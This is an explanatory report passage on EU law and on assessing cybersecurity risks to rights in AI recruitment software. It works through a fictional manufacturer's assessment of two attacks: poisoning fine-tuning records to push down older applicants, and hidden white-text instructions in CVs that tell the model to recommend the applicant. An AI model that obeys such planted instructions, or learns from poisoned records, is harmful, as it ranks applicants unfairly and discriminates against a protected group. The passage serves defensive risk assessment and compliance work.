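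The argument that the Act works mainly through enforcement is strongest for products like this tracker, which are not high-risk AI. Even for these, it slightly understates what the Act does before sale, because the security requirements to keep data confidential and collect little of it also protect privacy. For recruitment software, Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to assess risks to rights before release. If something goes wrong later, Article 82 is also easier to use than Article 57. The same national authority enforces both laws for a high-risk AI product, and under Article 82 it does not have to show that a cybersecurity risk is significant. Article 57 does require this, and a risk is significant only if an incident is highly likely, so a backdoor that could do grave harm but is unlikely to be used might not qualify.

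Enforcement also has practical weaknesses. Market surveillance authorities have long lacked staff and money, and they have far less experience than data protection authorities in judging whether an intrusion on someone's rights is justified. If a national authority doesn't act effectively, the Commission may take over in "exceptional circumstances", but Article 57 doesn't define those circumstances or set a deadline for the national authority. Critics worry that this vagueness could let the Commission use rights as a pretext for removing products for political reasons. They note that the Commission may already consider non-technical factors, such as a foreign government's influence over a supplier, when judging whether a cybersecurity risk is significant.

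The AI Act partly addresses the lack of expertise. Under Article 82, an authority must consult the relevant national body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality body, before it orders changes. Article 77 lets these bodies see documents that companies keep under the AI Act. Since July 2026, they have had to request the documents through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay and obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. If the documents are not enough, the body can ask the authority to organise a technical test. An equality body that suspected someone had poisoned the recruitment software to harm women could use this to have the model examined.

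These powers help only if somebody suspects a problem. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone who believes that a company has broken the Act complain to the market surveillance authority, but the Cyber Resilience Act has no equivalent individual right. The EU rules on collective lawsuits cover breaches of the Cyber Resilience Act only where they harm consumers, and a job applicant is not a consumer of the employer's software. Under new product liability rules for products sold from 9 December 2026, poor cybersecurity can make a product defective, but discrimination alone does not entitle anyone to compensation.

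### Rating how severe a harm would be

An assessor still needs a way to compare harms. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) offers a voluntary one. The Council of Europe is an international human rights organisation separate from the EU, and HUDERIA is its method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It measures severity in three ways and considers probability separately:

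- *Scale* is how serious the harm would be for the people affected.
- *Scope* covers how many people it would affect and for how long.
- *Reversibility* is how far they could return to their earlier position, and how much effort that would take.

The scope of a harm includes the share of a group affected as well as the total number of people. If an attack excludes 20 of the 25 disabled applicants for a job, the total is small, but it is 80% of the group. Whether a harm can be reversed depends on the person. An applicant with savings can wait for another vacancy, but someone whose residence permit depends on finding work may have to leave the country. The Council of Europe therefore suggests talking to people who could be affected, especially those with little say in how the system works. It also recommends considering whether a delay would make a harm harder to undo.

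The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* announcement gives the example of a hiring system biased against certain groups, and suggests adjusting the algorithm or adding human oversight. These measures could also help after a poisoning attack, provided the manufacturer also removes the poisoned records.

The method lets its users choose between numbers, a risk matrix and a written judgement. The 2021 proposal by Leslie and colleagues, which led to HUDERIA, included a "Risk Index Number". The disadvantage of such numbers is that the ranking of the risks can depend on how the assessor combines the ratings.

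Suppose a benefits office uses an AI assistant, and an assessor rates two attacks from 1 to 5. Attack A reveals the addresses of three people hiding from violent partners. Attack B delays several thousand families' payments by a month.

| | Scale | Scope | Irreversibility | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 11 | 25 |
| Attack B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 36 |

Attack A ranks first if the assessor adds the ratings, and attack B if they are multiplied. Nothing in the ratings shows which calculation is right. The Council of Europe suggests considering grave harms to a few people as well as milder harms to many. Keeping the three ratings separate makes this easier.

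### A risk model borrowed from climate science

Ratings alone do not show where a risk comes from. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) adapts a model that the UN's climate panel uses. A *hazard* is a source of harm, *exposure* is what the hazard could affect, *vulnerability* is what makes people or things susceptible, and *response* is what already reduces the risk. For the recruitment software, the hazard could be false training records and the exposure could be applicants' right to equal treatment. Applicants from a small group are vulnerable because a few false records can outweigh the genuine records about that group. The response includes filters and human review.

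In this model, likelihood depends on the hazard and the response. Severity depends on the hazard's intensity, what is exposed and how vulnerable it is. The assessor then weighs the system's benefits against the risk to decide whether the use is acceptable.

The model needs one change for deliberate attacks because an attacker, unlike a flood, can choose the group that is easiest to harm. Greater vulnerability can therefore make an attack more likely as well as more severe, and a strong defence for one group may lead the attacker to target another. An assessor who estimates likelihood and vulnerability separately could miss these effects.

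Ferrigno and colleagues also distinguish between assessing the breach of a legal duty and directly assessing the effect on a right. Articles 57 and 82 differ in a similar way. They favour including direct effects and suggest describing each situation in which people will use a system, listing the rights involved, and deciding which the system supports or harms. For the recruitment software, hiring and choosing staff for redundancy would be separate situations, because the affected people and the possible harm differ.

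### Can anyone put a score on a right?

Ferrigno and colleagues go on to propose a formula for comparing different uses of a system. The assessor ranks the rights involved in each situation by importance. In a list of y rights, the right in position x has a weight of y/x. The formula adds the weights of the rights that prevail and subtracts the weights of those that suffer:

$$\text{Degree} = \sum_{\text{prevailing}} \frac{y}{x} \;-\; \sum_{\text{harmed}} \frac{y}{x}$$

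A higher score means a lower risk. Suppose a way of using the recruitment software leads to discrimination but respects privacy and data protection, and the assessor ranks non-discrimination first, privacy second and data protection third. The score is 1.5 + 1 − 3 = −0.5, so the company should drop this use. If the assessor adds the right to an effective remedy in fourth place, and the software respects that too, the score becomes 2 + 1.33 + 1 − 4 = 0.33, and the company should keep the use. Adding a right to the list makes the use look acceptable, even though the discrimination has not changed.

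The formula also leaves out how likely a harm is and how many people would suffer it. Ferrigno and colleagues present it as a simple aid within a mainly qualitative method, so these omissions are not a reason to reject the rest of their approach. But they support the common objection to scoring that respecting one person's privacy does not make up for discriminating against someone else.

The objection is stronger when a company weighs rights against its costs. Suppose a defence costs €200,000 and would prevent an attack that has a 1% chance of unfairly excluding 500 applicants. If the company values the harm to each excluded applicant at €2,000, the expected harm is €10,000 and the defence looks wasteful. At €50,000 each, the expected harm is €250,000 and the defence looks worthwhile. The decision depends on a value that the company made up and the applicants had no say in.

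A defender of ratings can reply that a company has to decide which risk to deal with first. A team that finds twelve possible attacks three months before release cannot fix them all at once. If it refuses to rate harms to rights, it will probably start with the attacks that would cost its customers most. An authority can also challenge a written rating, for example by asking why the team rated the exclusion of disabled applicants as only a moderate harm.

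EU law allows rights to be limited. Courts ask whether a restriction has a legitimate aim, is suitable and necessary to achieve it, and does more good than harm. But they require a public-interest reason for limiting a right, and a manufacturer's wish to save money on a defence against attacks would rarely qualify. Some rights, such as the ban on torture, allow no balancing at all.

It is therefore most defensible to rule out certain outcomes first, however unlikely they are, and then use ratings to prioritize the remaining risks. The Council of Europe's method allows for this, since a company can decide before any detailed assessment not to build a system whose use is incompatible with human rights.

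Taken literally, "unacceptable at any likelihood" would rule out almost every product, because no manufacturer can reduce the chance of a successful attack to zero. A European Union ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 suggests a more practical test. It prohibits the sale of AI systems that create realistic intimate images of people without their consent. If a system was not built for this purpose, the ban applies only when such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Those safeguards must account for foreseeable attempts to get around them.

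A manufacturer could apply the same test to other outcomes it has ruled out, such as an assistant revealing where someone is hiding from a violent partner. The manufacturer would then have to guard against every known, repeatable way of causing that outcome, even one an attacker would probably never use. If it could not do so adequately, it would have to remove the function that makes the attack possible or not sell the product.

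## How would the assessment of one product run?

This example uses the recruitment software to show how a manufacturer might combine these steps in one assessment. All figures about the manufacturer, its customers and the attacks are fictional. The example follows the order of the draft standard prEN 18282: circumstances and assets, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and documentation.

CEN-CENELEC plans to publish the standard on 12 January 2027. Standards bodies normally vote a second time after the comment stage. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), AI standards skip this second vote if the first is positive, and comments are then held for the next version. This means the published standard could contain an error that somebody pointed out months earlier.

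Only the introduction, the list of contents and some of the definitions are free to read. The method is in Clauses 5 to 12 of the full CEN-CENELEC draft, which costs at least €149.80 from DIN. The example follows the order of the public headings, but its details are not requirements of the standard. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

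### Circumstances and assets

Ten employers run the software on their own servers. Together they fill 50 vacancies a year and receive 400 applications for each, or 20,000 in total. Recruiters usually choose whom to interview from the top 20. About 1,000 of the applicants are over 55. Every January the manufacturer fine-tunes the model on 10,000 past applications and the recruiters' decisions on them.

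CEN-CENELEC distinguishes a system's *environment* (long-term factors such as the employers' servers) from its *circumstances* (short-term conditions). Both matter in this assessment. For example, a recruiter who reads 50 applications in a quiet month may read only 20 in a busy one, so an attack does more harm in the busy month.

The assets include the fine-tuning records, the weights, the hiring criteria, the applications and a fair ranking. The draft takes the Cyber Resilience Act's definition of risk and adds a note about harm "to an organization". Arzt and colleagues point out that the Act covers risks to whoever receives the product, not to its maker. Here the recipient is the employer, so neither reading clearly includes applicants.

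The manufacturer therefore also needs the companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), which covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The cybersecurity draft is meant to feed into that wider process, not replace it.

### Looking for vulnerabilities

In November, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) published advice for recruitment software in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They turn Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act and the Act's list of technical documentation into a toolkit of guiding questions for developers. They worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank, and divide AI-assisted recruitment into five stages. The questions below apply that approach to two threats, but they are examples for this product and do not come from the toolkit.

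| Stage | Poisoned fine-tuning records | Hidden text in an application |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing (extracting facts from documents) | Does the software extract dates that reveal someone's age? | Does it extract text that a recruiter cannot see? |
| Representation (turning text into numbers for comparison) | Do CVs that differ only in their dates get similar numbers? | Does the hidden text change the numbers? |
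| Scoring | Do older applicants score lower than they did with last year's model? | Can an instruction raise the score? |
| Shortlisting | How many older applicants narrowly miss the top 20? | Who loses a place when someone else's score rises? |
| Final decision | Do recruiters read any low-ranked applications? | Would a recruiter notice that the score does not fit the CV? |

Punzi and colleagues assume that the developer uses another company's model without fine-tuning it. This manufacturer does fine-tune the model, so it also has to ask who supplied each record and who could have changed it. Punzi and colleagues leave quantitative evaluation of the toolkit to future work, so the questions are a good way to find gaps, but answering them doesn't prove that none remain.

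In this example, the answers reveal two vulnerabilities. The first is that one recruiter's account can supply up to 3,000 of the 10,000 fine-tuning records without anyone checking them. In the attack on US income data by Jagielski and colleagues, two false records for every genuine one were enough to harm a small group. About 500 of the fine-tuning records come from applicants over 55, so a similar attack on that group would need about 1,000 false records, which the account could supply. The second is that the software passes all the text in a CV file to the model, including white text on a white page.

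### Is an applicant an "unauthorised third party"?

In the poisoning threat, someone with a recruiter's account adds false applications from people over 55, all marked as rejected. The person might be a dishonest recruiter or an outsider with a stolen password. In the hidden-text threat, an applicant adds a hidden instruction telling the model to recommend them.

The draft's introduction refers to attempts by "unauthorized third parties", but its definition of cybersecurity for AI systems refers to "malicious third parties". A hidden instruction is probably unauthorised, as discussed earlier. Malice is harder to establish, because some applicants may have copied a CV template without knowing it contained hidden text.

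CEN-CENELEC's definition of indirect prompt injection does not mention malice, so the manufacturer can include hidden instructions in the assessment without deciding whether each applicant meant harm. A hidden list of skills fits the definition less clearly because it gives no instruction. It may not be an adversarial example either, since the draft defines that as an input with a small change. The manufacturer should test for it anyway, because it can distort the ranking in the same way.

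The assessment of the poisoning threat covers dishonest recruiters as well as outsiders, because a recruiter is allowed to record decisions but not to invent applicants.

### Setting limits before estimating the risk

CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025), a draft of general principles for the Cyber Resilience Act, puts the criteria for accepting a risk before the risk assessment. The final version, which was published on 18 November 2026 according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, may differ.

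The manufacturer sets two limits:

- A successful poisoning attack must not go unnoticed for more than a month.
- Hidden text must not get an unqualified applicant into the top 20 in more than 5% of testers' attempts.

### How many people would poisoning affect?

Let p be the probability of a successful attack in a year, N the number of applicants over 55 in a year, and t the share of a year that passes before someone discovers the attack. The expected number of people affected is

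$$E = p \times N \times t$$

If the attack lasts six months, the poisoned model ranks 1,000 × 6/12 = 500 older applicants. If someone finds the attack after one month, the model ranks about 83.

Employers who watch only the shortlists could plausibly take six months to notice the attack. The shortlist is the top 20 of 400 applicants, or 5%, so about four of the 83 older applicants should make it in a normal month. If the attack halves that number to two, employers couldn't draw a firm conclusion from one month, because chance alone would produce two or fewer in about one month in five. After six months, they would see about 12 older applicants on the shortlists instead of 25, and a total that low would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

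No published figures show how often such attacks succeed. The manufacturer's experts estimate the yearly probability of a successful attack at between 0.1% (one in 1,000 years of use) and 5% (one in 20 years).

| Yearly probability | Expected number affected if found after one month | Expected number affected if found after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 4.2 | 25 |
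| If the attack succeeds | 83 | 500 |

For a six-month attack, the expected number ranges from 0.5 to 25. The highest estimate is 50 times the lowest entirely because nobody knows the likelihood, so calculating the other inputs more precisely would not narrow the range. CEN-CENELEC allows an assessor to judge likelihood subjectively, in words or numbers, but the manufacturer should state that its range is a judgement rather than a measurement.

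The average also differs from what would happen in any single year. At the highest probability, the average is 25 people a year, but the attack would affect nobody in about 19 years out of 20 and 500 people in the other. Over a five-year support period, the chance of at least one successful attack is between 0.5% and 23%. A manager who saw only "0.5 people a year" could easily dismiss a risk of unfairly ranking 500 people.

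The assessment also needs to define "affected". All 500 would get a lower score because of their age, but only about 12 would lose a place in the top 20. The assessment should give both figures, since some recruiters may read past the top 20.

### Hidden text is easier to count

The manufacturer can measure how often applicants use hidden text. With the employers' permission, it searches 2,000 past applications and finds hidden instructions in 12, or 0.6%. A sample of this size suggests a true rate between about 0.3% and 1%. For 20,000 applicants a year, that means about 120 attempts, probably between 60 and 200.

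In tests without defences, half of the attempts put an unqualified applicant in the top 20. About 60 other applicants (between 30 and 100) would therefore lose a shortlist place to hidden text each year, or about 6% of the 1,000 places. The average is informative here because the losses happen throughout the year rather than in one rare event.

The search can find only the kinds of hidden text that the manufacturer knows about, and more applicants may try the trick if word spreads that it works. Even so, a few days of work reduced the uncertainty about this threat to a factor of about three. A similar search of the manufacturer's own records would not show how often someone will try to poison them next year.

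### Rating the harm to rights

The manufacturer rates both harms by scale, scope and reversibility, the three measures in the Council of Europe's method.

| | Poisoned records | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Serious: less access to work because of age | Moderate: a lost place, but not because of a protected characteristic |
| Scope | Up to 500 people, including every older applicant during the attack | About 60 people a year, spread across all groups |
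| Reversibility | Low once the employers have filled the vacancies | Low once the employers have filled the vacancies |

Hidden text causes more people to lose a shortlist place, so a ranking by number of people affected would put it first. The manufacturer rates poisoning as more severe because the harm falls on one group that discrimination law protects. This rating is a judgement, and the assessment should include the reason for it so that others can challenge it.

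Finding the poison early also makes the harm easier to reverse. If it is found after one month, many vacancies may still be open, and the employers can rescore the applicants with a clean model. After six months, the employers will have filled most of the vacancies.

### Choosing measures

The manufacturer chooses these measures, arranged under the draft's five headings:

| | Poisoned records | Hidden text |
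|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Accept at most 200 records from each recruiter's account | Send the model only text that is visible on the page |
| Detect | Compare scores for pairs of CVs that differ only in their dates | Compare the text in the file with the visible text |
| Respond | List applications by date of arrival instead of score | Hold the application for a recruiter |
| Resolve | Remove the false records, retrain and rescore | Score the application again without the hidden text |
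| Control | Have recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked applications | Score each application separately |

With a limit of 200 records per account, an attacker would need five accounts to add 1,000 false records. This should make an attack less likely, but nobody knows by how much, so the manufacturer keeps its original range of probabilities.

The paired CVs are more useful to a manufacturer that doesn't know the likelihood of an attack. If they reduce the time to discovery from six months to one, they cut the number of people affected by 83%, from 500 to 83, however likely the attack is. The manufacturer still can't say whether this spares an average of 0.4 people a year or 21.

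The manufacturer also runs this comparison before release, so any poison in the released product must be something the first set of pairs could not detect. For example, the poison might lower scores only for older nurses. The monthly comparison therefore uses new pairs based on that month's vacancies. To check that a month is a realistic detection time, the manufacturer secretly plants false records in a test copy and measures how long its staff take to notice the result, which is three weeks.

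With the measures against hidden text in place, testers succeed in 5% of attempts, which just meets the limit. If real applicants did equally well, 120 attempts a year would take shortlist places from about six other people.

### Residual risk, and who may accept it

Clause 12 of the draft has headings for documenting the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests, and the instructions for use. The entry on residual risk might contain the following:

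| | Poisoned records | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.1% to 5% a year, a judgement | 60 to 200 attempts a year, estimated from a sample |
| Harm with the measures in place | Up to 83 older applicants ranked unfairly per attack | About six lost shortlist places a year |
| Not covered | Poison in the pre-trained model, or an effect too small for the paired CVs to reveal | Kinds of hidden text that the testers did not try |
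| Within the limit? | Yes, if discovery takes no more than a month | Yes, but with no margin |

The manufacturer has to decide whether to accept these risks. prEN 18228 requires the provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. It places the policy for setting those criteria under management responsibilities, so senior managers should sign the decision instead of leaving it to the engineers who did the tests. An employer cannot accept the risk on behalf of its applicants, but it needs to know what risk remains so that it can check low-ranked applications.

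In its draft principles for the Cyber Resilience Act, CEN-CENELEC lets manufacturers set their own criteria but requires them to consider the state of the art, applicable standards and how people will use the product. Signing off on a risk does not make it lawful, and a market surveillance authority could still decide that one month is too long or that 5% is too high.

Manufacturers have few examples to compare their limits with. In July, *AI ACT and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, listed a technical report on assessing effects on fundamental rights as still under development. The companion draft is also unfinished, and its German comment period ended only on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

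### Where a colour would mislead

Many companies would put both risks in a red-amber-green matrix instead, which is faster. In this typical example, the probabilities are for one year.

| | Minor harm | Serious harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely (10% or more) | Amber | Red | Red |
| Possible (1% to 10%) | Green | Amber | Red |
| Rare (below 1%) | Green | Green | Amber |

If the manufacturer rates the harm from poisoning as severe, the risk is amber at a probability of 0.1% and red at 5%. The colour therefore depends on a guess about the probability, but a manager who sees only the finished matrix would not know that. Hidden text is almost certain to occur every year. If the manufacturer rates its harm as minor, it gets the same amber as poisoning at the low estimate.

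The matrix also does not reflect the benefit of the most useful measure. Finding the poison after one month instead of six would spare more than 400 people from unfair ranking, but discrimination against 83 people would probably still count as severe, so the colour would not change. Yet revising the probability slightly, from 0.9% to 1.1%, would change it from amber to red.

A matrix is still useful for showing managers a dozen risks on one page. The manufacturer should write the range of probabilities and the number of people affected next to each colour.

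### Where a vulnerability score would mislead

Security teams often rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. The base score combines how easy the flaw is to exploit with its effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Version 4.0 is the newest, but the widely used version 3.1 has a simpler formula. The table shows one reasonable way to rate the two vulnerabilities with version 3.1.

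| | Hidden text | Poisoned records |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the attack | Low | High |
| Access needed | None | An ordinary account |
| Effect on integrity | Low | High |
| Points for ease of attack | 3.89 | 1.62 |
| Points for impact | 1.41 | 3.60 |
| Score, rounded up | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Both vulnerabilities score 5.3, or "medium", although one could deprive a few people of a place and the other could lead to discrimination against hundreds. If another assessor rated the effect of hidden text on integrity as high, that vulnerability would score 7.5, well above poisoning.

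The CVSS base score leaves out how often attackers use a flaw, how many people they would harm and whether those people belong to one group. Version 4.0 has an optional rating for physical safety but none for discrimination. CVSS works better for conventional flaws, such as a bug that lets an attacker run code on the server through the software that opens CV files. The manufacturer should use CVSS for those flaws and assess harm to applicants separately.

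### What evidence would change the decision?

Better data on attacks would narrow the range of probabilities. If 12 comparable products had each been in use for five years without a successful attack, a yearly probability above 5% would be unlikely. Ruling out a probability above 1% with similar confidence would take about 300 years of combined use. Both estimates depend on somebody noticing every successful attack. If half went unnoticed, the manufacturer would need twice as many years of evidence.

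Even this might not change the decision about poisoning, because the limit is on how quickly the manufacturer finds an attack, regardless of how likely one is. A repeat of the secret test would matter more. If staff took four months to notice the false records, a real attack could affect about 333 older applicants, and the manufacturer would have to improve its monitoring or stop training on customers' records. A confirmed attack on a similar product would justify suspending that training while the manufacturer checked its own data.

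For hidden text, the manufacturer should repeat both the search and the attack tests. Suppose next year's search finds hidden instructions in 5% of applications instead of 0.6%. There would be about 1,000 attempts a year, and at a 5% success rate, about 50 people would lose a place instead of six. The product would still meet its limit on the success rate, although the harm would have grown eightfold. The manufacturer should therefore also set a limit on the number of lost places.
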